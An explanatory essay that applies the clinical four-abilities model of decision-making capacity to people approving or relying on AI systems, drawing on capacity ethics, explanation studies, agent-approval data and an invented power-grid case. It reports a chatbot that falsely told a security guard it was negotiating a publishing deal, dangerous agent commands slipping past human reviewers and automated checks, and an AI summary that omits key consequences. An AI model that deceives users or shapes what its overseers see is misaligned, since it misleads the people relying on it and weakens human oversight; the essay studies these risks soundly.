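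She argues that people value consistent, well-reasoned decisions because those who reason badly tend to defeat their own purposes. In medicine, the usual purpose is the patient's own good. Since most ordinary adults must count as having capacity, their ability to look after themselves must be good enough. She therefore defines capacity as the ability to track one's own interests at least as well as most people can.

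People who can judge their own interests may still act against them, for example by choosing cheaper care to spare their families the cost. Hawkins thinks that someone who lacks this ability should not be free to disregard his own welfare, because that freedom would not be meaningful for him. A critic could accept the rest of her argument and reject this step, since a man who judges his own interests badly may still know that he wants to leave his savings to his children.

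In practice, she would keep the four abilities and add an exception. A patient who has all four would lack capacity for a decision only if both of these were true:

- there is good evidence that she is making a serious mistake about her own welfare
- she has a condition known to make such mistakes more likely than they are in ordinary people.

A serious mistake means irrevocably choosing something much worse for oneself than an easily available alternative. To identify one, assessors would consider how happy the patient is likely to be under each option, how far she could engage with the people and projects that matter to her, and how much she would suffer. They would judge this from her own point of view as she lived with the results, which may differ from what she wants today. Terence has a good chance of full recovery, so he appears to be giving up many years that he would have valued.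 The answer is less clear for a patient with long-standing severe anorexia, little chance of recovery and a poor quality of life, and Hawkins would let that patient refuse.

The table gives the verdict each standard would probably produce, assuming that every patient has all four abilities.

| | Process alone | Culver and Gert | Hawkins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood | Can decide | Can decide | Can decide |
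| Dialysis patient who prefers to die | Can decide | Unclear | Can decide |
| Depressed woman who fears ECT | Can decide | Cannot decide | Cannot decide, if severe depression is shown to make such mistakes more common |
| Terence | Can decide | Probably cannot decide | Cannot decide |
| Patient with long-standing anorexia | Can decide | Unclear | Can decide |

The proposal has several safeguards. A psychiatrist with special training and experience of the patient group would make these judgments together with other people, and they would have to justify their conclusions to one another. Relatives and ordinary clinicians would not make the judgments. If the psychiatrist and the others could not agree that the patient was making a serious mistake, she would decide for herself. Hawkins does not want anyone to adopt the proposal until researchers have gathered the evidence it needs and worked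 out its central terms.

The obvious objection is that this is paternalistic. She replies that paternalism is wrong only towards competent adults, so the objection assumes that Terence is competent, which is the question in dispute. That is fair, but it does not show that he is incompetent. Her better reply is that the second requirement leaves ordinary people free to make terrible choices. In 2022, Pickering, Newton-Howes and Young proposed finding some people incapable because their decisions are harmful. She rejects their proposal because it lacks this protection.

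Hawkins admits that her proposal violates value neutrality as usually stated, but she argues that it still serves the rule's two purposes, which are to stop assessors imposing values that do not serve the patient and to protect the freedom to make mistakes. However, Terence's future point of view is an unreliable guide. If treatment works, it will probably change how much he values being thin, and he may be glad of the treatment partly for that reason. A Jehovah's Witness who received blood against his will and later left his religion might be glad too. Hawkins can treat the two differently only because Terence has a clinical condition and the Witness does not, so her argument depends heavily on the second requirement.

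That requirement causes a further problem because it concerns groups. Suppose that 10 in 100 ordinary adults would make a serious mistake about a certain choice, and that 30 in 100 people with some condition would. If the condition only adds to the mistakes people would make anyway, about 10 of those 30 would have chosen as badly without it, and nobody would have stopped them. Assessors who overruled all 30 would wrongly overrule those 10, and could not tell which people they were. They could reduce the proportion of people wrongly overruled by applying the exception only to conditions that make serious mistakes many times more common.

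### Avoiding the question of capacity

Some writers prefer to bypass the question, at least in hard cases. *A pragmatist's guide to the assessment of decision-making capacity* (Zhong, Sisti and Karlawish, 2019) describes a patient with a history of bipolar disorder who refuses intravenous antibiotics for a serious infection. The patient accepts the risks but expects to beat the odds, having survived worse. The patient also sleeps five hours a night, feels energised and talks fast. Clinicians could reasonably disagree about whether this is confidence or the beginning of mania.

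Before trying to settle that, Zhong and colleagues would ask whether the team is prepared to treat the patient by force, which might mean restraints, detention and constant observation. If the patient is stable and could take tablets at home, forced treatment would probably do more harm than good, and the team would discharge the patient with or without capacity. If the infection is about to become fatal, the team may be willing to use force, and then it has to assess capacity.

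This can spare patients and staff a pointless dispute. The interviews in *Difficult Capacity Cases* also suggest that a request to assess capacity sometimes hides a different problem. One psychiatrist described a woman who refused emergency care but had called for help herself and not resisted getting into the ambulance. The psychiatrist thought she wanted someone to look after her. For cases like this, psychiatrists stressed listening to patients and giving them hope.

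But a finding of incapacity can matter even if nobody would use force, because it may bring in a relative who can find a treatment the patient will accept. A published reply, *Test for decision-making capacity in common law countries is not the test outlined by Zhong et al*, adds that the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities obliges assessors to help people attain capacity as far as possible. The United States has not ratified the convention, but almost every other country has. A team that skips the assessment may never discover that the patient needed help to attain capacity. The shortcut also doesn't help patients who agree to treatment but lack the capacity to decide about it.

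Fogal and Schwan would drop the concept of capacity altogether. They argue that when the threshold rises with risk, a finding of incapacity already includes a judgment that the patient's safety outweighs her freedom. The finding cannot justify taking the decision away from her, because it is itself the conclusion that someone should do so. It also hides the paternalism, since doctors record that she lacks capacity when their real reason for overriding her is that her choice is too dangerous. Fogal and Schwan think paternalism is sometimes justified, but that doctors should be open about it.

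They want to replace capacity with a validated measure of how autonomous a patient's decision is, scored by degree. The score alone would not normally determine who decides. Doctors would weigh it against the patient's values and welfare, the harm that treatment might do, and fairness. In their example, a man refuses a toe amputation and will probably die without it. A doctor might write that his refusal was partly autonomous, but not autonomous enough to outweigh saving his life.

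That record would be more honest than a bare finding that he lacked capacity, and easier to challenge. But doctors might weigh the same considerations differently, which would make patients' protection less predictable. Fogal and Schwan are not greatly worried, because they think the present system already violates some patients' autonomy and fails to protect others. They have not yet developed the measure, and they leave open how the law would treat it. They also allow for a score above which the patient's choice would always prevail, set so that most adults could reach it. For those adults, the new system would work much like a capacity test with a fixed threshold. The main change would be for patients below that score, whose wishes would still count as a reason to let them decide.

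## Studies of people deciding about AI systems they do not fully understand

Capacity depends on the decision as well as the person, so a healthy adult who could easily decide about an operation may be unable to make a harder decision. Some decisions about AI output may be that hard. People approve commands they have barely read and act on advice they cannot check. None of the studies described here used a capacity instrument, so they are only indirect evidence about the four abilities. Most concern understanding or expressing a choice. They contain little evidence about appreciation, such as whether someone who knows that AI systems make mistakes believes that the answer in front of her could be wrong.

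### Whether explanations improve comprehension or confidence

Researchers who study AI explanations often ask people to rate their own understanding, which is a much weaker test than asking them to restate the facts in their own words, as capacity assessors do. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 128 people looked at charts meant to show how AI systems reach their predictions, with and without a written explanation by a language model. With the explanation, they rated their own understanding 0.35 points higher on a five-point scale and their trust 0.26 points higher, but these ratings do not measure whether they understood the charts better.

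People's ratings of their own understanding can be inaccurate. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Chromik and colleagues, in which people felt they understood an AI system after reading explanations of it but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases. It also cites Rozenblit and Keil's finding that people think they know how a bicycle or a zip works until they are asked to explain it in detail. Assessors expose this kind of false confidence when they ask a person to restate the facts, but not when they use a rating scale.

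*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned people to one of three kinds of explanation or to none. Participants estimated both the true answer and the AI's prediction, so the researchers could test their understanding of the AI directly. For an AI that predicts rents, one kind of explanation would score how much each feature of a flat, such as its size, affected the prediction. Another would name a single change that would have altered the prediction, such as ten more square metres, and the third would give a range of such changes. Only explanations that gave a range significantly improved both understanding of the AI and trust, as measured by behaviour, compared with no explanation.

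Explanations may also leave decisions unchanged. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes a test of a prototype for scheduling nurses' shifts. Users looked more at the part of the screen that held the explanation, and four of them linked explanations to being more willing to follow the AI's advice. But with explanations, users did not accept significantly more advice and were no more confident in their decisions. This is relevant to reasoning as well as understanding, because a person can read a reason without giving it any weight. The researchers compare the users' engagement to the effect of "placebic" explanations, which raise trust whatever they contain.

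False confidence matters most for people who cannot check the answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) points out that someone who can solve a problem unaided does not need the AI's explanation. The people who need it can follow the explanation but cannot tell whether the answer is right, like a student with basic physics who reads a solution to a competitive exam question. Many patients can likewise follow their doctor's explanation without being able to tell whether the doctor is right.

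### Teaching grandmasters what a chess program knows

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach four of the world's top chess grandmasters concepts taken from AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. They searched its neural network for concepts that it used in its own games but that were absent from human games, and kept only those that another AI system could learn from examples.

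Each grandmaster first tried four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. The researchers then showed them AlphaZero's preferred moves and calculations for the same puzzles, without explaining them in words. Finally, the grandmasters tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

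| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 |

All four improved, though one by only one puzzle. No comparison group tried the new puzzles without the teaching, so part of the gain could have come from practice or from the new puzzles being easier.

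The grandmasters' comments are better evidence of understanding as the four-abilities model defines it. In one position, AlphaZero's planned line used a bishop to provoke a pawn move that would weaken the opponent's king, then retreated the bishop to the square where the grandmaster had wanted to put it immediately. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster explained in their own words why provoking the pawn move was clever. Restating an idea like this would satisfy a capacity assessor, but the final puzzles required more, because the players had to recognise the idea in an unfamiliar position.

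One AlphaZero concept taught to the grandmasters involved gaining space on the board rather than winning back lost material, at some risk to the king. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle on this concept before the teaching but missed AlphaZero's move in a different puzzle afterwards. Schut and colleagues concluded that this player had probably not learned the concept. They also noticed that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one. Those players had considered the right move but had trouble weighing it, which is closer to a problem with reasoning than with understanding.

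The study shows that the most expert people can learn some knowledge that humans did not already have. It cannot show how much of that knowledge they can learn, because the researchers had already discarded the concepts that were hard to teach to another program. It also does not suggest that an ordinary club player could learn the same concepts from a few examples.

### Accepting a proof without understanding it

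In mathematics, people can sometimes be certain that an AI system is right without knowing why. The Jacobian conjecture concerned polynomial maps, rules that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian of a map is a quantity calculated from its rates of change. If it is never zero, the map sends points that are close enough together to different places. The conjecture held that if the Jacobian is a non-zero constant, no two points go to the same place, however far apart they are, so the map can always be reversed.

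In 2026, the AI model Fable helped to find a map that disproves this in three dimensions. It turns the numbers *x*, *y* and *z* into three new ones:

first: (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

second: *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

third: 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The Jacobian of this map is −2 everywhere, but the map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the output doesn't determine the input. Anyone who can work with fractions can check this. For the second point, for example, the third coordinate of the output is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

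In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) called the verification extremely quick but wrote that the construction looks like "a massive miracle". By his count, 1,329 coefficients must vanish for the Jacobian to be constant, while a typical polynomial of this kind has only 120 adjustable coefficients. Mathematicians worked out a geometric explanation only afterwards.

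A student who checks the arithmetic has good reason to accept the result, even if she does not understand why the coefficients cancel. Few other decisions about AI output can be checked this way. If an AI system advised Ruth, the invented heart patient, to refuse her operation, she could not confirm the advice by putting numbers into a formula.

Researchers who publish a result must be able to explain what it means as well as know that it is correct, because other researchers will ask. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027 partly for this reason. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. The committee feared that people who wrote such papers would be unable to answer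 basic questions about their work.

Every submission therefore needs a video in which an author explains the paper. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for 20 to 30 minutes on the problem, the ideas behind the proofs and the main difficulties. Authors may prepare their slides with AI, but a human author has to give the talk, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Patients do something close to this in the MacCAT-T, but there a clinician can ask a follow-up question when an answer sounds memorised. An author can record a rehearsed script that an AI system wrote.

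The committee describes the rules as experiments. Its public list has 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years, but the count does not measure how many authors did not understand their papers.

### Approving an AI agent's actions

An AI agent that carries out tasks on someone's computer may ask permission before each step. Each answer the user gives expresses a choice, and companies can count these answers. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users of an agent that writes and runs software approved 97 per cent of its requests to take individual actions but rejected 39 per cent of the plans it presented.

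The 97 per cent could reflect sensible decisions, since most of the commands were probably harmless. To find out how people respond to dangerous ones, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Each tester saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests, and only 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands. The published overlap implies that 110 of the dangerous commands got past both the tester and the check.

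Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this kind of decline "approval fatigue". Fatigue can explain only part of the problem, because about five in six testers approved the command even when it came early. Some may not have read it, and others may have read it without recognising the danger. The figures do not separate these lapses of attention from failures of understanding.

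The results warrant caution because the testers worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than people working on their own code. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that people review permission requests badly, since it published the figures to justify replacing most of those requests with its automated check.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, suggests that how closely they monitored an agent depended on how risky the task felt and how much they trusted the agent, but also on time and tiredness. Clinicians are usually advised to assess patients at their best, whereas a permission request comes whenever the agent reaches the next step, however tired the user is.

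Someone who clicks "approve" without reading has still expressed a choice clearly, and would probably get full marks for that ability in a capacity interview. A clear choice therefore should not be treated as evidence of the other three abilities. Many users also stop making separate choices. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off, so those users had agreed in advance to actions they had not seen.

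### Why consent to AI may fail

Agreeing in advance to unknown uses is also the main worry in writing about consent to AI. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) discusses people whose personal data is used by companies to train AI systems. A voice actor may agree to a company using her recordings for audiobooks, but the resulting system could imitate her making a political endorsement. She cannot foresee everything the system might produce, and her own abilities are not at fault, since nobody could have given her a complete disclosure. She also cannot fully withdraw her consent later, because removing the influence of her recordings from a trained system is very difficult.

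In other cases, someone could have disclosed the facts but did not. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) describes tuberculosis screening in Tanzania, where software may classify a patient's chest X-ray without any clinician reviewing the result. The paper reports that nobody tells these patients that an AI system read the X-ray, or how often it is wrong. A capacity interview based on what the patients had been told would miss this omission, just as it would miss a simplified disclosure in medicine.

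Full disclosure might still not be enough. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) argue in *Knowledge Isn't Power* that robots with human-like behaviour trigger social instincts that people may be unable to resist, even when they know the robot has no feelings. They cite a robot that kept people helping it for nearly 30 per cent longer by adapting its script to their cultural background. If they are right, users could resemble the brain-injured patients who described their own deficits accurately but did not use that knowledge when making decisions. The argument is plausible, but the example does not show that informed people would have behaved the same way.

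### A proposal to test the people who approve AI systems

Someone who approves an advanced AI system for use makes a decision that affects many other people. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, want such decision-makers to show that they understand what they are approving. The researchers think a safety case, the written argument and evidence that a system is safe, is becoming less reliable as evidence that its writers understand the system, because companies are under pressure to move quickly and AI tools can write documents that look coherent even if nobody understands them.

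They name four things that the decision-maker has to understand:

- the argument and evidence that the system is safe
- the system itself and the setting in which people will use it
- the decision, including what would follow if it were wrong
- why this is the right decision to be considering, rather than some alternative.

The decision-maker has to show five capabilities for each of them. The table lists each one next to the closest of the four abilities. The researchers do not make this comparison.

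| Capability | What the decision-maker has to do for the safety argument | Nearest ability |
|---|---|---|
| Explain | Retell it in their own words | Understanding |
| Reason | Trace how its main claims follow from the evidence | Reasoning |
| Predict | Say what would change if, for example, some evidence proved weaker | Reasoning |
| Challenge | Find plausible flaws in it | None |
| Revise | Say how it would have to change to support the decision | None |

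This is justifiably a much higher standard than patients have to meet. Capacity tests are lenient because people who fail them lose control over their own lives, whereas an executive who fails to show that she understands an AI system loses only the authority to expose other people to it.

None of the listed capabilities corresponds to appreciation. An executive could explain every risk and still not believe that an accident might happen at her own company. The third capability, describing what would follow from a mistake, comes closest, but a person can do that without believing that she could be making the mistake.

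Barrett and colleagues do not expect anyone to understand everything, so they have the decision-maker keep a register of what she does not understand and record whether her decision depends on it. If she does not know how a safety test works internally but needs only its result, she can leave that gap. If her decision depends on an assumption she only partly understands, she has to learn more, justify relying on someone who does understand it, or decline to decide. The register can list only the gaps she has noticed, so some of the tests she takes are meant to reveal others. In one, she defends the safety case without help from AI, and in another, she responds to a plausible but flawed answer from an automated tool.

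A team of four tried out the method over 12 weeks by playing roles at a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write its software. They devised tests for all four items and all five capabilities, but nobody took them, so it is unknown whether real decision-makers would pass or whether those who passed would make better decisions. Drawing up the statements of understanding led team members to admit gaps in their own knowledge, even though they had worked on the safety case.

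The researchers do not settle how far a decision-maker may rely on other people's understanding. A chief executive might defer to the head of technology, who defers to the head of research, who defers to the safety engineers. Each may have good reason to trust the next, but this trust justifies the decision only if the engineers understand the system themselves.

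## Which ability would fail first with a far more capable AI system

No published study appears to have examined which of the four abilities would fail first if people had to make decisions about an AI system far more capable than they are. The closest work covers consent to AI and human control over it, but does not distinguish between the abilities. Any answer is therefore an inference with weaker support than the findings about patients, because nobody has tested people on such decisions.

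### Rising demands instead of falling abilities

In the clinic, the decision stays much the same while illness weakens the person who has to make it. With a more capable AI system, the person may be perfectly healthy while the decision becomes harder. The four-abilities model covers both situations because capacity is relative to the decision. Let *a* be how much of an ability a person has and *r* how much of it the decision requires. The person falls short when

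*r* > *a*

Dementia lowers *a*, whereas a more capable AI system raises *r*.

The order in which patients lose abilities may be a poor guide to which ability would fail first with a far more capable AI system. Understanding seems to decline early in Alzheimer's disease partly because memory fails, but a healthy official can remember a page of facts or keep it on her desk. With AI, the first ability to fail would be the one whose demands first exceed what people can do.

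### Three meanings of "first"

An ability could be the first to fall short of what the decision needs, the first to score low on a test, or the first to fail without the person noticing. These may be different abilities.

If Ruth, the invented heart patient, cannot follow her surgeon's explanation of the stroke risk, she will notice and can ask him to explain it again. But if a simplified explanation leaves that risk out, she can still get full marks for understanding and has no reason to ask about it.

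### Approving a redesigned power grid

Suppose an AI system has rewritten the software that controls a country's power grid, and no engineer can follow the whole design. Joan, an invented official, has to approve or reject it on the basis of a one-page summary by the same AI system. According to the summary:

- the present software reacts too slowly when the wind drops, which caused three blackouts last year
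- the new software would control every large battery and switch on the network
- it should prevent most blackouts but could cause one during the changeover
- the alternative is to build backup power stations, which would cost more and prevent fewer blackouts.

An assessor adapts the MacCAT-T interview to this decision, rating each answer from 0 to 2.

| Item | Joan's answer | Rating |
|---|---|---|
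| Understanding: problem | "When the wind drops, our software can't keep up. The lights went out three times last year." | 2 |
| Understanding: proposal | "The new software would run all the big batteries and switches." | 2 |
| Understanding: benefits and risks | "Far fewer blackouts, though we might get one while we change over." | 2 |
| Appreciation: problem | "It's our grid. I was in the control room for the last one." | 2 |
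| Appreciation: proposal | "Yes, I think it would help us." | 2 |
| Reasoning: consequences | "We'd stop having a blackout every few months." | 2 |
| Reasoning: comparison | "Backup stations would cost more and do less." | 2 |
| Reasoning: consequences not in the summary | "Nothing else comes to mind." | 0 |
| Reasoning: consistency | She approves the software because she wants fewer blackouts. | 2 |
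| Choice | "I approve it." | 2 |

Joan scores 6 out of 6 on understanding, 4 out of 4 on appreciation, 6 out of 8 on reasoning and 2 out of 2 on choice. She loses points only on the item about unmentioned consequences, which comes from the version of the interview used in *Behavioral and Psychological Symptoms Impact Clinical Competence in Alzheimer’s Disease*. An assessor applying the standard for patients might well find that she has capacity.

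But her full marks for understanding show only that she understood what the page says about the software. Suppose the page leaves out two consequences of the redesign. Operators would stop practising manual control, so within a few years nobody could run the grid without the AI system. Every substation would also run the same code, so a single error could shut them all down at once. Joan would understand either point immediately if somebody mentioned it, and a careful human engineer might have put both on the page. The problem would be more serious if the redesign had a consequence that nobody could explain to her in words she knows.

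### The case for understanding

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer argues that a superintelligent AI would probably have options that human concepts barely fit. The chapter illustrates this with imaginary humans who serve ants, as people hope such an AI would serve them. In one scenario, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters near ant colonies, so they breed anteaters on farms and drop them beside the colonies so that they can kill the anteaters there. Sometimes an anteater eats many ants first. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards, because they cannot grasp what an anteater farm is. If the gap between Joan and the AI system were that wide, she could not learn from any summary what she was approving.

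A failure of understanding this severe would also impair appreciation and reasoning, but either of them could fail earlier, so understanding would not necessarily fail first.

Some of the missing facts may not exist yet. *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent* (2024) points out that some AI systems can change how they operate after people have agreed to use them, and concludes that informed consent to such systems is impossible. Joan can still understand that the software will change in ways nobody can predict, and take this into account, so her own understanding would not be at fault.

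The main objection is that patients need to understand a treatment's outcomes, not how it works. Ruth can decide about her operation without knowing how a heart-lung machine works. The expert panel's list for the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab also left out how the drug works. Joan might likewise need to know only how often the lights would go out, who could switch the software off and what would happen if they did.

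This objection is strong when somebody has measured the outcomes. Researchers know how often lecanemab causes side effects because they gave it to many patients and counted. The objection fails for a new national grid, because nobody can test one on a thousand copies of the country. It also fails in the extreme case that Conitzer describes, where the ants cannot grasp the outcome itself.

People can also check some results, such as the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, without understanding them. A computer-checked proof might establish that the new software never overloads a power line, and Joan could rely on it without reading the code. But the proof would cover only the properties that somebody had thought to specify. Someone would still have to use reasoning to work out everything else the software must never do.

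### The case for appreciation

Joan could also repeat every fact correctly without grasping what it would mean for her and everyone else who depends on the grid. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) draws on the philosopher L. A. Paul's work on experiences that are hard to judge beforehand because they change what a person values. For example, an AI system can estimate a person's chance of success in a career, but not what it will mean to become the person who has had that career. Ji worries that a probability or score can make such a future look more settled than it is.

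Ji also describes a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems in his spare time. A chatbot praised them, claimed to be negotiating a publishing contract with a 100,000-yuan advance, and told him where to meet an agent to sign it. He prepared carefully, but the meeting never took place. He later printed more than five hundred pages of the conversation and took them to the company's office to ask for an explanation.

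The guard apparently understood what the chatbot told him and acted sensibly on it, but his mistake was to believe it. An assessor who followed Grisso and Appelbaum would probably not count this as a failure of appreciation, because his false belief came from the chatbot and not from impaired thinking. Joan could make a similar mistake without any impairment if she agreed that AI systems make errors but did not believe that the page on her desk could contain one.

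Whether appreciation would fail first depends on how it is defined. In the model's sense, there is little reason for appreciation to get harder as AI systems become more capable, because a complicated fact, once understood, need not be harder to believe than a simple one. On Buchanan and Brock's wider definition, Joan would also have to understand what life would feel like if nobody could run the grid by hand. But most people are bad at predicting their feelings even about ordinary medical outcomes, so many would fall short of this definition even without more capable AI.

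The case for appreciation is stronger if "first" means first to fail unnoticed. People often notice when they cannot follow an explanation, but they feel that nothing is wrong when they do not believe that a danger concerns them. The other abilities can also fail unnoticed. Joan may overrate her understanding of the proposal, or assume that there is nothing else to consider because nothing else comes to mind. But an assessor can expose these gaps by asking her to explain the proposal or name another consequence. It is harder to find out whether she believes that the summary could be wrong, because she can say so without believing it.

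### The case for reasoning

Following an idea is usually easier than finding it. A club chess player can see why a grandmaster's move is strong once somebody explains it, but might never have found it alone. As AI systems become more capable, people will therefore probably reach a stage where they can still understand any consequence that somebody points out but cannot find the important ones themselves. Joan has reached that stage, since she didn't think of either of the missing consequences but would have understood both.

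A simple calculation shows how the demands on reasoning could outgrow the demands on understanding. Suppose the redesign makes 100 changes and Joan understands every one. Any two of them might interact, so the number of pairs to consider is

100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950

At one minute per pair, considering them all would take her 82.5 hours, or about two working weeks. If the redesign made ten times as many changes, 1,000, she would have 499,500 pairs to consider, which would take about four working years. This estimate exaggerates the difficulty in one respect, because engineers divide systems into parts that affect one another as little as possible. But it also leaves out interactions among three or more changes.

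Joan also depends on the AI system for her list of options. She compares the new software with backup power stations because those are the two options on the page, and she would get full marks for that comparison even if a third option were safer and cheaper. Ji argues that AI systems can influence which possibilities people consider realistic before they start to choose.

Someone can also have the right information and be unable to use it. In another of Conitzer's scenarios, the humans are allowed to inform the ants but not to intervene directly. They manage to tell the ants where predators are, but the ants cannot always escape, and many still die.

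The best objection to the view that reasoning would fail first is that capacity requires very little reasoning. Nobody expects Ruth to discover the side effects of surgery herself, and only one item in the adapted interview requires the person to name consequences that the summary leaves out. If following an explanation is enough, Joan meets the reasoning requirement, and understanding would probably fail first.

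But patients can pass with so little reasoning partly because other people have already looked for the consequences. Researchers run trials, regulators review the results, and surgeons remember what happened to earlier patients. In Joan's case, only the AI system has examined the whole design. She could ask it what else might go wrong, and it might answer well, but her decision would then depend on the answer being honest and complete. An assessor who heard her repeat it could not easily tell how much of the reasoning was hers.

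Whether reasoning or understanding would fail first therefore depends on whether a human has to find the consequences or only follow them. For a decision like Joan's, where no other human has looked for the consequences, it seems reasonable to require more than following them. If so, reasoning would probably fail first, and understanding would fail later, when the AI system's plans no longer fitted human concepts.

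The problem with reasoning would probably also show up first on a test, if the test included questions about consequences that the summary does not mention. A simpler summary can raise the reader's score for understanding, but it does not help her think of what was left out.

### Why people would go on choosing

Expressing a choice would probably fail last, because saying yes to a new power grid takes no more ability than saying yes to a painkiller. This ability is also well preserved in dementia. The 71 patients in *Behavioral and Psychological Symptoms Impact Clinical Competence in Alzheimer's Disease* averaged 1.8 out of 2 for choice but only 3.3 out of 8 for reasoning. The 76 patients in *Anxiety Impacts Consent Capacity to Treatment in Alzheimer's Disease* also averaged 1.8 for choice, but only 0.9 out of 2 for thinking of consequences.

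Some people might be so overwhelmed by a decision about AI that they could not settle on an answer, which would at least alert others to the problem. It is more dangerous if people keep giving clear answers after the other abilities have failed, because organisations record the answer but seldom the thinking behind it. Joan's signature, for example, would look the same if she had given up trying to weigh the redesign.

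Ji calls a related danger the "illusion of opting", in which the outward signs of a serious choice remain while the person's ability to make one weakens. The term comes from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who distinguished opting from drifting. People who opt take up a momentous change as their own, while people who drift enter it through inertia or circumstance. Joan's country could drift into depending on the AI system through a dozen small approvals, even if every official who gave one scored well in an interview.

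Other people may also treat Joan's signature as settling whether the redesign is acceptable. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* argues that informed consent cannot make deficient healthcare permissible, because a health system owes patients safe care as a matter of beneficence and justice. An unsafe grid would likewise remain unsafe after Joan approved it, and most of the people it could harm would not have consented.

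### If nobody has the abilities

When a patient lacks capacity, somebody who has it usually decides instead. If the redesign is beyond Joan, it may also be beyond her minister and the country's best engineers. An assessor could then find that each of them lacks capacity, but could not use the four-abilities model to identify anyone better placed to decide.

Conitzer considers the possibility that AI will end up only somewhat ahead of people, perhaps understanding every subject as well as a very talented person could after a lifetime of study. With enough effort and help, people could then still contribute usefully to decisions. Conitzer doubts this, partly because people still lack a good intuitive understanding of quantum physics a century after its discovery. But physicists use quantum physics to make very accurate predictions, so people can sometimes make good decisions about things they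 do not intuitively understand.

If no human had the capacity to decide about this redesign, one option would be to let an AI system decide on people's behalf. A relative who decides for a patient can often rely on what the patient said and valued when she could decide for herself. But no human would ever have been able to decide about the redesign, so the AI system would have to work out what people would want if they understood it.

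Conitzer imagines humans setting up a council to do this for ants. The council decides that the ants would probably like some of them to travel at close to the speed of light, to watch other colonies develop faster, but its members disagree. Conitzer questions whether there is any fact about what the ants would want, since ants that could understand the question would be very different creatures. In Joan's case, the AI system would also have a conflict of interest if it approved the software it had designed.

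Refusing everything one does not understand can also do harm. In another scenario, the humans are allowed to act only in ways that ants can recognise. When a fungus spreads, they can lead infected ants away from the colony but cannot develop a drug against it, and many colonies collapse. If Joan rejects every design she cannot follow, the blackouts will continue. Her inability to judge the software does not in itself justify rejecting it, just as a patient's incapacity does not in itself justify operating.

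Lowering the standard until Joan passes would be hard to justify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry states that most ordinary adults must count as having capacity, a principle that protects people's choices about their own lives. Joan's decision affects millions of other people, so the principle does not entitle her to pass. The principle would be more relevant if an AI system offered Ruth a heart treatment that no doctor understood, since she would be risking mainly her own life.

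Changing the decision Joan has to make is a more promising approach. Even if Joan cannot judge the whole redesign, she may be able to judge a six-month trial in one town, with the old software on standby and operators who still practise manual control. Pistilli and Trevelin describe ordinary consent as having a particular purpose, reasonably clear outcomes and the possibility of withdrawal, all of which the trial would offer to a greater degree than the full redesign. *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent* similarly argues that imperfectly informed consent can be valid if institutions protect people's autonomy.

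Joan would first have to realise that the full decision was beyond her, which Barrett and colleagues suggest may itself be useful to understand. She could not learn this from her full marks on the one-page summary. A trial in one town might also fail to reveal an error that shuts down every substation in the country at once.
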